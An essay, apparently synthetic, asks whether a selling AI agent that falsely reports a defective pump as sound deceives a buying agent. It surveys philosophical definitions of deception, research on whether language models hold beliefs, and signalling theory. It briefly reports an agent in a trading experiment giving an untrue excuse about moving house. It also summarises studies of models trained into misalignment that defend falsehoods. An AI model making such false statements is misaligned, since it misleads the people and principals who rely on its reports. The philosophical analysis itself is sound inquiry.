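# Whether Misleading an AI Agent Counts as Deception When Agents Trade with Each Other

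## The standard definition of deception and the agents that now trade

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. They developed this definition using cases about people, such as students, spouses, con artists and prisoners under interrogation. Since about 2025, software has begun to shop, bargain and pay on behalf of the people who run it, and in some markets the seller is software too. A false statement about the goods can then pass from one program to another and determine the price before any human reads it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the receiving program believes anything, and so whether anyone has deceived it.

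### What the definition requires

The definition comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), where the philosopher James Edwin Mahon presents it as the traditional one. It breaks into four conditions:

- The target, meaning the party that receives the misleading signal, comes to have a false belief.
- The deceiver causes that belief.
- The deceiver causes it intentionally.
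- The deceiver knows or believes that it is false.

The argument about machines depends on the belief condition, which is the requirement on the target. The other conditions concern the deceiver, and two examples from *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) show why they are needed. In the first, a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message and the receiver gets the position wrong. This is not deception, because the sender never intended to cause a false belief. In the second, a tennis umpire calls a ball in when it was out, and the player believes the call, as the umpire intended. This is a mistake rather than deception, because the umpire believed the call too.

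Philosophers have proposed several amendments to the standard definition. Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe the statement is true. On that version, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but persuades a friend that it is, deceives the friend if the bridge is in fact dangerous. This matters in trade because a seller can vouch for goods without testing them. Carson also counts keeping alive a false belief that the target already had. Mahon adds that the deceiver must work through evidence. If Andrew makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on Ben's brain, he has not deceived Ben, but he has if Ben comes to believe in them by reading a book of bogus proofs that Andrew wrote. The loosest versions also count making someone lose a true belief. These amendments are all open to argument, but each describes the target by the beliefs it gains, keeps, loses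 or fails to gain, so dropping the belief condition would be a much larger change than any of them.

Lying, deceiving and misleading are distinct. If Sophie untruthfully tells Nicole that she got no homework today, hoping that Nicole will believe it, she has lied even if Nicole does not believe her, because a lie requires only an untruthful statement and the intention that it be believed. Deceiving someone requires actually causing them to believe something false. Someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday, in order to catch a thief, deceives the thief only if the thief believes they are going away. They have not lied in either case, because packing a bag states nothing. Misleading, as many philosophers use the word, also includes causing false beliefs by accident, as when Steffi announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk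 on C. S. Lewis.

Deception does not require a false statement. Suppose John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived him without lying. A seller could deceive a buyer the same way by listing a machine's recent repairs and leaving out the crack in its casing.

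When the philosophers say "mislead," they still assume a listener who has beliefs. For machines, it helps to use the word more broadly, to mean sending a signal that makes its receiver act as if something false were true, whether or not the receiver has beliefs. Someone who holds a lit match under a thermostat's sensor misleads the thermostat in this sense, because it turns off the heating as if the cold room were warm.

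On the traditional account of lying described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a liar must address someone they take to be a person, able to understand the statement and form beliefs from it. A speaker therefore cannot lie to something they recognise as a goldfish, dog or robot, but can lie to a wax dummy they mistake for a human being. The definition of deception has no such requirement and applies to anything that can have beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants. A seller can therefore deceive a buying program that is not a person, but only if the program can hold a false belief.

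### How one AI agent buys from another

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over several steps and can take actions such as bargaining or paying. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for, who bears the gain or loss. A sale between two agents involves a selling agent, a buying agent and a principal behind each.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market of this kind, which the AI company ran for a week among 69 of its employees. Its model, Claude, first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office messaging system without going back to their principals for approval. In one exchange, a buying agent asked for any kind of bicycle and mentioned a budget of up to $100. A selling agent offered a folding bike, about ten years old,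 for around $75. The buying agent pointed out that the tires and latch needed work and proposed $55. The selling agent countered with $65, and they agreed on that price. In the only run of the market with binding deals, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees met at the end to exchange the goods.

The buying agent could not look at the bicycle, so it relied on the selling agent's description, which in this case admitted the faults. Another message in that market falsely excused a slow reply by saying the agent had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online, and nobody seems to have lost anything, but the example shows how easily an untrue statement can pass between two agents with no person watching.

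Commercial use is growing quickly. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) quotes Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, who describes "a bit of a turning point" and attributes it to mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis has counted more than 138 million agent payments on the blockchain Base. That count does not show how many of the payments also had an AI agent as the seller. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for payments between agents, some of them worth fractions of a cent. One of the company's examples is a logistics agent that pays for freight, reserves a loading bay and buys temperature-monitoring data while a shipment is on the road, within spending limits set by its owner. Mastercard's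 newer tools run on x402, an open-source payment protocol that the crypto company Coinbase revived. Roberts expects agents to use such tools to haggle over whether a piece of data should cost 50 cents or 75.

A payment protocol sets which messages the parties exchange and who must check what. AP2 is another protocol current in 2026, and its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases made while the human is absent. Such a purchase runs roughly as follows.

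1. The principal approves a set of limits on what the agent may buy and pay. This happens on a screen that must run on ordinary, predictable code, with no language model involved.
2. The buying agent searches for the goods and approaches one or more merchants. A language model may be handling the merchant's side too.
3. The two sides settle what is in the basket and at what price. The protocol leaves this step to other software. An earlier text from AP2 listed real-time negotiation between buyer and seller agents as a long-term aim.
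4. The merchant signs a record of the goods and the price, and the buying agent signs its acceptance with a key of its own. The merchant's software checks that the two records match and that the purchase stays within the principal's limits.
5. The company that holds the principal's payment details makes a similar check and releases a credential, and the merchant's processor takes the money. Receipts go to the buying agent, to that company and, where there is one, to the card network.

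A human only needs to approve the limits at the start, though AP2 also has a mode in which the principal reviews and approves the finished order. The later checks are meant to catch forged approvals, altered orders and overspending. None of them compares the goods with their description. AP2 makes the merchant responsible for the integrity of the inventory, and the signed records can serve as evidence of what each party saw if there is a dispute.

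### A defective pump and a three-line argument

Suppose a firm needs a used pump and sends its buying agent to find one. A selling agent has one, knows that it is defective, and reports it as sound. The buying agent pays $7,000. A sound pump would be worth $10,000 to the firm, but a defective one is worth $4,000, so the firm loses $3,000. The firm is the principal, and people there see only a receipt.

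Sixty of every hundred such pumps are defective. With no report to go on, then, a pump is worth on average

0.4 × $10,000 + 0.6 × $4,000 = $6,400,

and paying $7,000 for one means an expected loss of $600. A competent buying agent would turn the offer down. A pump that is certainly sound, on the other hand, brings a gain of $3,000 at the same price. The report is what moves the buying agent from refusing to paying, so the selling agent has misled it in the wide sense. Under AP2 the sale could go through without a hitch, because the signatures would match, the price would be within the limit, and the order would describe a sound pump, just as the firm had asked.

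The puzzle about the buying agent does not depend on whether the selling agent can know or intend anything, which a sceptic about machine minds may also doubt. The same puzzle arises if a sales manager who has read the inspection report types the false description.

The argument that nobody has deceived the buying agent is short:

1. Deception requires that the target come to have a false belief.
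2. An AI agent has no beliefs.
3. Therefore misleading an AI agent is not deception.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The selling side may still have done wrong by breaking a contract or causing a loss for which it should pay. But what it did to the buying agent would be the same kind of act as jamming a lock or feeding a slug into a vending machine, and some courts have taken much the same view of machines.

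One could reject the second premise by holding that an AI agent can have beliefs, or states close enough to beliefs to count. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, describes the question as "heavily debated". Some sceptics Thormann cites regard language models as parrots that repeat patterns from their training text. Others suggest that a model is playing a character, so any beliefs belong to the character and not to the model. If the second premise is false, the standard definition can stay as it is, and the pump sale counts as deception under it.

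One can also deny the first premise. On this view, the belief condition was a convenient way of describing human victims, and a signal is deceptive because of its effect on the receiver's behaviour and its benefit to the sender. It is enough that a false report led the buying agent to pay a sound pump's price for a defective one and that the seller profited. Thormann notes that definitions of AI deception often refer only to behaviour because the beliefs are in dispute. But the word may then cover cases that few people would call deception, perhaps including the thermostat and the match.

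The remaining reply is to accept both premises and argue that the selling agent deceives the buying agent's principal, the firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers a rough precedent, in which a customer who types false answers into a bank's cash machine can be lying to other people through the machine. By the same reasoning, the selling agent deceives the firm through its report to the buying agent. But the cash machine is an example of lying, which, unlike deception, doesn't have to succeed. For the firm to be deceived, somebody there must end up with a false belief that the selling side caused and intended, and nobody there has read anything except a receipt for one pump at $7,000.

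## Whether an AI agent can hold a false belief

Philosophers disagree about what it takes even for a person to believe something, so whether an AI agent has beliefs depends partly on which account of belief one starts from. In the pump sale, the question is whether the buying agent believes that the pump is sound after reading the seller's report.

### Two accounts of belief

Thormann describes two main traditions. Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner representation with a certain role, such as tracking the truth to guide action. Someone who believes that a pump is sound has an inner state that represents it as sound and that would change if they saw a crack in the casing. Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to behave in a way that the belief best explains. On this view, if the most useful way to predict a buyer's behavior is to assume that they want a working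 pump and believe that this one works, then they do believe it, whatever is going on inside them.

The two accounts call for different evidence that an agent holds a belief. A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers set through training. Given some text, the model computes how likely each word or word fragment is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In doing so, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A representationalist would search the activations for a pattern that marks "the pump is sound" as true and affects whether the agent pays. An interpretationist would look at the agent's questions, offers and payments. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on the interpretationist account, a belief need not correspond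 to any particular internal state or involve consciousness. An interpretationist can therefore attribute beliefs to a language model even if it only does arithmetic, while a representationalist would need more evidence than fluent conversation.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes interpreting both an AI system's mechanisms and its behaviour in terms of states such as believing or wanting that something is so.

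### The case against belief

Sceptics who regard language models as parrots think it is a mistake to read any beliefs into their output. Those who favour the role-play view grant that talk of beliefs helps people make sense of it. Berger and Dung (2026) compare several such views in *Mask or Mind?*, a draft whose first author is Thormann under another surname. In one of their examples, researchers asked a GPT model what made it anxious, and it described a racing heart and sweating palms before a speech. The model has no heart or palms, so it was evidently producing what an anxious person might say.

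According to Berger and Dung, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues hold that all of a chatbot's output is role-play. Hamlet kills Polonius because he mistakes him for Claudius, but the actor playing Hamlet does not share that false belief. Likewise, if a buying agent writes that it is glad to have found a sound pump, the belief that the pump is sound would belong to the character of a satisfied buyer. The model itself would have no such belief, so the selling agent could not have given it a false one.

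Sceptics also point to unstable answers. A person's belief usually shows up in much the same way however one asks about it, whereas a language model may change its answer with the wording of the question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give the example of a model that puts the probability of an event at 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If each dollar staked wins two, the bet is worth

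0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.80

per dollar on average, so a model that held the 60% belief and wanted money ought to accept.

Some of this inconsistency may be impossible to remove. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any system whose choices reflect next-word probabilities will make forecasts that contradict each other. Someone could then offer it bets that it would accept but that together guarantee it a loss. Its preferences would also be circular, so a trader could charge it for a series of swaps that left it where it began. This would be a serious weakness in a buying agent, but it is a weaker argument against the agent having beliefs, because people also contradict themselves, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and we still take them to have beliefs.

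*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an inner representation as a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it roughly respects logic and survives rephrasing. A model that represents "the pump is sound" as true should represent "the pump is not sound" as false.
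- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects, whether pumps, cities or numbers.
- **Use:** the model draws on it, in the way one draws on a belief, when producing its output.

Early attempts to find such a representation did badly on coherence. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small separate program trained to tell, from a model's activations alone, whether the model is processing a true or a false sentence. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on sentences like "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

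Even a better probe could give misleading results. Well-settled facts are also claims that most people accept and can easily check, so a probe trained on them might detect acceptance instead of truth. In the pump sale, it might detect only that the listing contains the word "sound".

The evidence on uniformity is also mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the pattern for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Whether a model uses a representation is hard to test because nobody can fully explain how a model gets from its activations to its output. But researchers can alter the pattern and see whether performance suffers. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella in the rain, then switches to a newspaper after researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. That would be some evidence that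 the model was using the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets all four criteria.

### The case for belief

Many sceptics argue that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model may track what is true because that helps it predict text.

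The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend the view that language models can have beliefs on interpretationist grounds. Smolin and Wilder quote them as holding that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Berger and Dung add that the supposition must do well on a combination of accuracy, precision and ease of use.

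Cappelen and Dever, whom Thormann places in the same camp, start from ordinary descriptions of chatbots as answering questions and acknowledging mistakes. They argue that something that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. A sceptic can reject the first step by saying that the chatbot only appears to answer. But describing a buying agent without such words is awkward. It asks about the casing, offers less when it learns of a crack and pays when the report is clean. Anyone can predict this behaviour by supposing that the agent wants a sound pump and believes the report, whereas predicting it from the weights is impossible in practice.

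Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that one could test a model's beliefs by offering it bets, as economists do with people, because a model cannot receive the winnings. A buying agent still gains nothing for itself, but it commits its principal's money, so there is now much more behaviour to interpret than when they wrote.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs, some of which were probabilities and others decisions, such as whether to vote a player out or take a bet.

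They then supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 outputs. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

log-odds of yes = *a*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> × (log-odds of *z*),

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the researchers estimate *a*<sub>j</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> from the data. The larger *b*<sub>j</sub> is, the more abruptly the model switches from no to yes as its belief passes a threshold. The pump sale has such a threshold. Paying $7,000 is worthwhile if

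*z* × $10,000 + (1 − *z*) × $4,000 > $7,000,

which is true when *z* is above 0.5. A buying agent that acts on its beliefs should refuse at 0.4, the share of used pumps that are sound, and pay once the report has pushed *z* past 0.5.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even when the decision was posed in a way, or in a setting, that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, which suggests that the answers did not come from many separate habits.

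This is good evidence for belief on the interpretationist account, at least in capable models when the unknown is a yes-or-no question. Werewolf is most like the pump sale, because the model has to judge what other players say when one of them has a reason to mislead it. But the test measures how consistent a model's answers are with each other, and they can be consistent whether the belief behind them is true or false. A representationalist would also want to know what *z* corresponds to inside the model.

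In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used activations to test whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that figure's errors as true. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and set its scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then had models play 15 characters, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period, and wrote 120 false statements that each character would probably have believed.

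In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers given in character. The model then took on the character's identity in 98.4% of checks, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. When the researchers inserted one of these false claims as the model's own answer and replied that many experts disagree, the model stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time.

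More thorough character training raised the score by 0.124. After that training, the model defended the false claims 62.3% of the time and reasoned from them 70.1% of the time when answering further questions. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the score for falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28. That model defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time.

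These results are some evidence against the view that a language model only plays roles, because the researchers found something fairly steady underneath the role. They also mean that when a buying agent says it believes a report, this is weak evidence that it does. But they do not establish that models have beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand and acknowledge that their probes may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Their experiments also changed the character that a model played, while a selling agent only supplies a false report about one item.

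Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are similarly divided, arguing that language models have genuine inner representations but leaving open whether they have stable enough dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more experiments may not settle them. Still, the premise that an AI agent has no beliefs is far from established. An interpretationist should reject it for a capable buying agent that behaves consistently. For a representationalist it remains open, mainly because the evidence on uniformity and use is incomplete.

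### Thormann's generalized belief

One can try to bypass the dispute by asking for less than a belief. A functional belief is a state that does the work of a belief in guiding behaviour, whether or not it belongs to a mind. Thormann gives an exact version, which he calls a generalized belief, in a 2026 draft that he marks as subject to change. He defines it together with a generalized desire. A system has both if it meets two conditions:

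1. A belief-like state with content *p* and a desire-like state with content *q* have the joint function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about *q*, provided that *p* is true.
2. Each state can vary without the other. If *p* changes enough while *q* stays the same, the behaviour changes, and so it does if *q* changes enough while *p* stays the same.

Thormann uses "function" to mean the reason the states exist. Either a designer intended them to have this effect, or training or some other selection process favoured them because they had it. A generalized belief can be false because a state whose function is to track something can fail to track it on a particular occasion.

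The condition that the states vary separately excludes things that are too simple. A table's four legs keep it steady so that people can sit at it, but the table cannot shed a leg when its owner wants people to sit elsewhere. Thormann also excludes an animal's warning call, assuming that it always triggers the same flight response. The call carries both information about a predator and a command to flee, and the response does not separate the two.

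The requirements for a generalized belief are weaker than Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief. A generalized belief has to guide behaviour, so it meets their criterion of use, but it need not be uniform and can be fairly inaccurate. Thormann imagines a chatbot that is trained to please its users and represents all their ideas as brilliant. This representation is systematically false but still does what training selected it to do.

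He then uses generalized belief to define what he calls strategic deception. A system strategically deceives another agent if all of the following hold:

- Its behaviour gives the other agent a false generalized belief, or keeps it from acquiring a true one.
- It has the generalized belief that the content in question is false.
- It behaves this way because it has a generalized desire for the other agent to be wrong and a generalized belief that this behaviour will achieve that.

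Thormann's definition follows the standard one closely but replaces ordinary states with generalized ones. It requires more of the deceiver than the behavioural definitions by Dung and Tarsney do. Thormann specifies generalized belief in the target so that the definition covers one AI deceiving another, but he would allow ordinary belief instead for a human target. If the buying agent has a generalized belief that the pump is sound, it meets the definition's requirement for the target, without anyone having to decide whether it has a mind.

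### From a coin slot to a language model

A coin slot that accepts a slug, a metal disc with the size and weight of a coin, has no generalized belief. It has a state that normally accompanies payment, but nothing in it functions as a separate goal, so the same disc always produces the same result. It resembles the warning call in this respect. A vending machine with an adjustable price comes closer to having one, since the same coins may buy a drink one day and not the next.

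Thormann accepts that a thermostat passes the test. It can be in various states of the form "the temperature is *x*", and its owner can set the target temperature separately. If someone in a cold room warms the sensor with a hand, the heating stays off. The sensor is warm, so the thermostat's state is false only if it is about the room. Under Thormann's notion of function, it is about the room, because the designers put the sensor there to control the room's temperature. If the person knows that the room is cold and wants the thermostat to register otherwise, they have strategically deceived it.

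A script that buys a pump whenever a field in the listing reads "sound" fails Thormann's test for the same reason as the coin slot. It seems more sophisticated than a thermostat because it deals with prices and descriptions, but its goal is part of its one rule and cannot vary. If the programmer adds a setting that makes it buy defective pumps for spare parts, it passes. Under this test, a few lines of code would therefore make it possible for a selling agent to deceive the script, although the false entry and the firm's $3,000 loss would be the same. It is not obvious that this sort of flexibility should matter so much to whether a seller has deceived someone.

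A buying agent built on a language model can weigh evidence by comparing the report with the price, asking for a photograph, and trusting a seller less if it has misreported goods before. Suppose 40 of 100 pumps are sound, and the agent knows that sellers report all the sound pumps and half of the defective ones as sound. Then 70 pumps are reported as sound, and each of these is sound with probability 40/70, or about 0.57. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the agent should pay. If sellers reported every pump as sound, the report would carry no information, and the agent should refuse. It should also act differently on the same report if the firm wanted a pump only for its parts.

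Behaviour like this fits both of Thormann's conditions over a huge range of contents. It is less certain whether the states inside the model have the right causal role. Sturgeon and colleagues cite work in which researchers made a model more truthful by shifting its activations along the pattern for truth. Thormann mentions experiments in which a model placed Seattle's Space Needle in Paris after researchers altered activations that seemed to store a fact. But those researchers found the activations by a different method from the one truth probes use, and Thormann considers it unclear how far the patterns that probes detect guide behaviour.

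Thormann's account implies that putting a hand on a thermostat's sensor deceives the thermostat. Most people would call this deception only in a manner of speaking, so the case may refute the account. Thormann's definition refers to deceiving another "agent", and one could deny that a thermostat is an agent. But he does not define "agent", and if the word excludes thermostats, the missing definition would largely determine who can be deceived, and generalized belief would add little.

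A more convincing reply is that Thormann is defining a technical concept, not analysing the ordinary one. He concedes that his definition does not suit people, or AI systems with genuine beliefs and intentions, and offers it for systems where the existence of such states is disputed. A technical concept can cover a thermostat without being mistaken, just as physicists can say that someone holding a heavy box motionless does no work.

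The thermostat does limit what one can prove with the account, though. Thormann agrees that a thermostat has generalized beliefs and no mind, so a sceptic can grant that a buying agent has generalized beliefs and still deny that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense. To answer the sceptic, one needs a further difference between the agent and the thermostat, and interpretationists find it in how the behaviour of each is best explained. Thormann allows that for a thermostat, a simple mechanical explanation may be better than one in terms of beliefs. No mechanical explanation of the language model's purchase is nearly as simple and useful as saying that it believed the report.

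### Where the belief would be

If the buying agent believes that the pump is sound, it should be possible to say what has the belief. The model's weights are a poor candidate. They normally stay fixed while an agent is at work, so nothing the selling agent writes can change them. The same weights can also serve many agents at once. In the office market that Anthropic ran, Claude bargained for both buyers and sellers. If the model itself held the beliefs, Claude would have been both the deceiver and the deceived when a selling agent gave a buying agent a false description of a bicycle.

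The report about the pump is in the text of the conversation, and the model uses that text to compute its next words. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may update its beliefs temporarily in this way. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people interact with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He credits this entity with quasi-beliefs, which Berger and Dung explain as states that pass the interpretationist's test, whether or not they are real beliefs. On this view, the selling agent misleads the entity tied to the conversation in which the buying agent reads the report.

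An experiment by Smolin and Wilder gives some support to treating conversations separately. They let models reason for a while, split the reasoning into branches and measured the belief in each branch. The beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so a running copy's belief can differ from the answer the model would have given at the start.

Agents that keep notes complicate this. Suppose the buying agent saves a note that the pump is sound and that it should pay on Friday. On Friday, it reads the note in a new conversation and pays. The new conversation never received the selling agent's report, but it can still acquire the false belief from the note, and the selling agent is still among the causes of that belief. Only a file exists between the two conversations, and on most accounts a file does not believe what is written in it. The selling agent has therefore misled two targets in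 one sale if the target is a single conversation, but only one, which lasts from the report to the payment, if the target is the whole arrangement of model, notes and instructions.

The belief might also belong to the character that the model plays. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, a model has to represent what each of them believes, but it doesn't have to share either belief. Similarly, a buying agent's model might represent a purchaser who trusts the report while the model's own activations mark the report as doubtful. The findings of Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this can happen.

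Berger and Dung borrow a test from Chalmers for when a character's beliefs become the system's own. If a model never drops the character and always does what someone with the character's beliefs would do, an interpretationist has no reason to call it pretence. A representationalist could still look for a difference between pretence and belief in the activations. How persistent the character must be is an open question. A buying agent might drop the character as soon as someone changed its instructions. But if it keeps the character throughout the sale, it pays $7,000 of the firm's money, just as a purchaser who believed the report would.

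## Definitions that look only at what a signal does to its receiver

If deception does not require a false belief, misleading a buying agent could be deception even if the agent has no beliefs. Biologists use the word this way when they describe many animals as deceptive without supposing that the deceiver or its victim believes anything.

### Deception among animals

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte list many similar cases in *Deception* (2017). Capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. Fiddler crabs that have lost a claw grow a weaker one that looks much the same, and frighten rivals with it.

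The philosopher Brian Skyrms put this usage into mathematical form in 2010, and Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, set out and criticise his account. It treats communication as a game. The world is in one of several states, which only the sender can observe. The sender sends a signal, the receiver responds with an action, and each gets a payoff that depends on the state and the action. For Skyrms, a signal is deceptive if all of the following hold:

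- It carries misinformation, meaning that it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state.
- Senders send it systematically.
- The sender gains and the receiver loses, compared with what each would have got if the receiver had known the actual state.

The information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q* is

log<sub>2</sub> [*P*(*q* | *m*) / *P*(*q*)],

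where *P*(*q*) is the probability of the state before the signal and *P*(*q* | *m*) is its probability afterwards. The result is negative when the signal makes the state less likely.

Suppose, as before, that sellers report all the sound pumps and half of the defective ones as sound. A good report then lowers the probability of a defect from 0.6 to about 0.43. When the pump is defective, the information the report carries about its actual state is log<sub>2</sub>(0.43/0.6), or about −0.5. The report brings the seller $7,000 that a fully informed buyer would not have paid, and it costs the firm $3,000. If sellers do this systematically, the report is deceptive in Skyrms's sense.

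The 0.43 is the share of well-reported pumps that are defective, and like the other numbers here, it doesn't have to describe a belief. Skyrms wanted his theory to cover bacteria, which also send and receive signals, so it refers only to how a signal changes the probabilities of states. The receiver needs only a way of responding that evolution or learning has fitted to those probabilities. A signal misleads such a receiver by triggering a response that suits a different state from the actual one. Fallis and Lewis add in a footnote that we might even want to talk about deceiving simple machines.

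Using probabilities instead of outright beliefs also helps with human buyers. After the report, the probability that the pump is sound is only 0.57. A human buyer who worked this out would pay, but would hardly believe outright that the pump was sound, so on a strict reading of the standard definition, the seller would not have deceived them. Fallis and Lewis give a similar example of a poker player whose big bet creates just enough doubt to make an opponent fold. They cite several philosophers who think that one can deceive people merely by changing how confident they are. There is therefore a reason to loosen the belief condition even when no machines are involved.

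It is less clear whose probabilities should count. If sellers report every pump as sound, the chance of a defect stays at 0.6 and the report misleads nobody. This makes sense if, as Fallis and Lewis assume, the receiver responds in the best way to the senders' habits, because it would then refuse to pay. But a buying agent that had learned from honest listings in another market might pay anyway. To count that agent as misled, we have to use the probability it acts on, like the number *z* that Smolin and Wilder estimated from models' answers. That probability is much closer to a belief than the share of pumps that are defective is.

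### Accurate probabilities and false content

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal misleads the receiver and benefits the sender, but they think his tests for misleading and for benefit are both too broad. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. Your probabilities go from 1/3 for each cup to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. One of the two remaining cups is also empty, but your probability that it hides the ball has gone up, so Skyrms's test counts what you saw as misinformation, even though you made progress by ruling out a cup.

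To fix this, they count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay on the same subject, measures accuracy by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true state. The false pump report still misleads on that measure, because it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to a defect when there is one.

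The remedy has the awkward result, though, that a predator's flash no longer counts as deceptive once male fireflies have adapted to the mimics. The flash then rules out the possibility that no female is there and raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator by the same factor. Even a male that flies to a predator therefore had more accurate probabilities after the flash than before it. Fallis and Lewis accept this result and consider the flash sneaky but not deceptive.

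The same thing can happen in trade. Suppose a buying agent writes to sellers without knowing whether they have a pump. Half have none, 20% have a sound one and 30% have a defective one. If sellers misreport pumps as before, a report of a sound pump raises the agent's probability that the seller has a defective one from 0.3 to 0.43. By the accuracy test, a seller who lies about a defective pump has improved the agent's information. If the agent had first asked whether the seller had a pump and learned that it did, the agent would have started from 0.6, and the same lie would have misled it by lowering that probability to 0.43. It seems implausible that whether the lie counts as deception depends on whether the agent asked that question first.

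Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, later proposed an account on which mimicry does mislead, because the signal has a content that can be true or false, as a sentence does. This account fits the pump sale well, because the report's content is that the pump is sound, which is false whatever probability the buying agent started with.

Another problem is that a signal can pass Skyrms's test for the sender's benefit even when the sender has no incentive to keep sending it. In one game that Fallis and Lewis describe, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth, but an uninformative signal would have earned 12. The sender may therefore have sent the misleading signal by accident. In the pump sale, an uninformative report would have lost the seller the deal, so the benefit does help explain the false report. Martínez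 objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that theories like Skyrms's also count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

### What a signal is for

Artiga and Paternotte leave benefit and harm out of their definition. People tell white lies, and in one experiment they cite, some participants told lies that left them slightly worse off and someone else much better off. Similarly, a selling agent might falsely tell a firm that a pump has been sold, to stop the firm from buying a pump that doesn't suit it. That would be deception even though the seller loses a sale.

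Under one definition, something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone or keeping information from them, and succeeds in doing so. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists, whether through a designer's intention or natural selection. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms its group, but the call is a mistake rather than deception, because alarm calls exist for the correct information they often carry about predators.

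Artiga and Paternotte do not settle on one account of what it is to be misinformed. One option they mention is that a state is misinformative if the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing it under certain conditions, and those conditions are absent. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is in such a state, and so is a buying agent that records a defective pump as sound. This is probably the clearest sense in which something without beliefs can be wrong.

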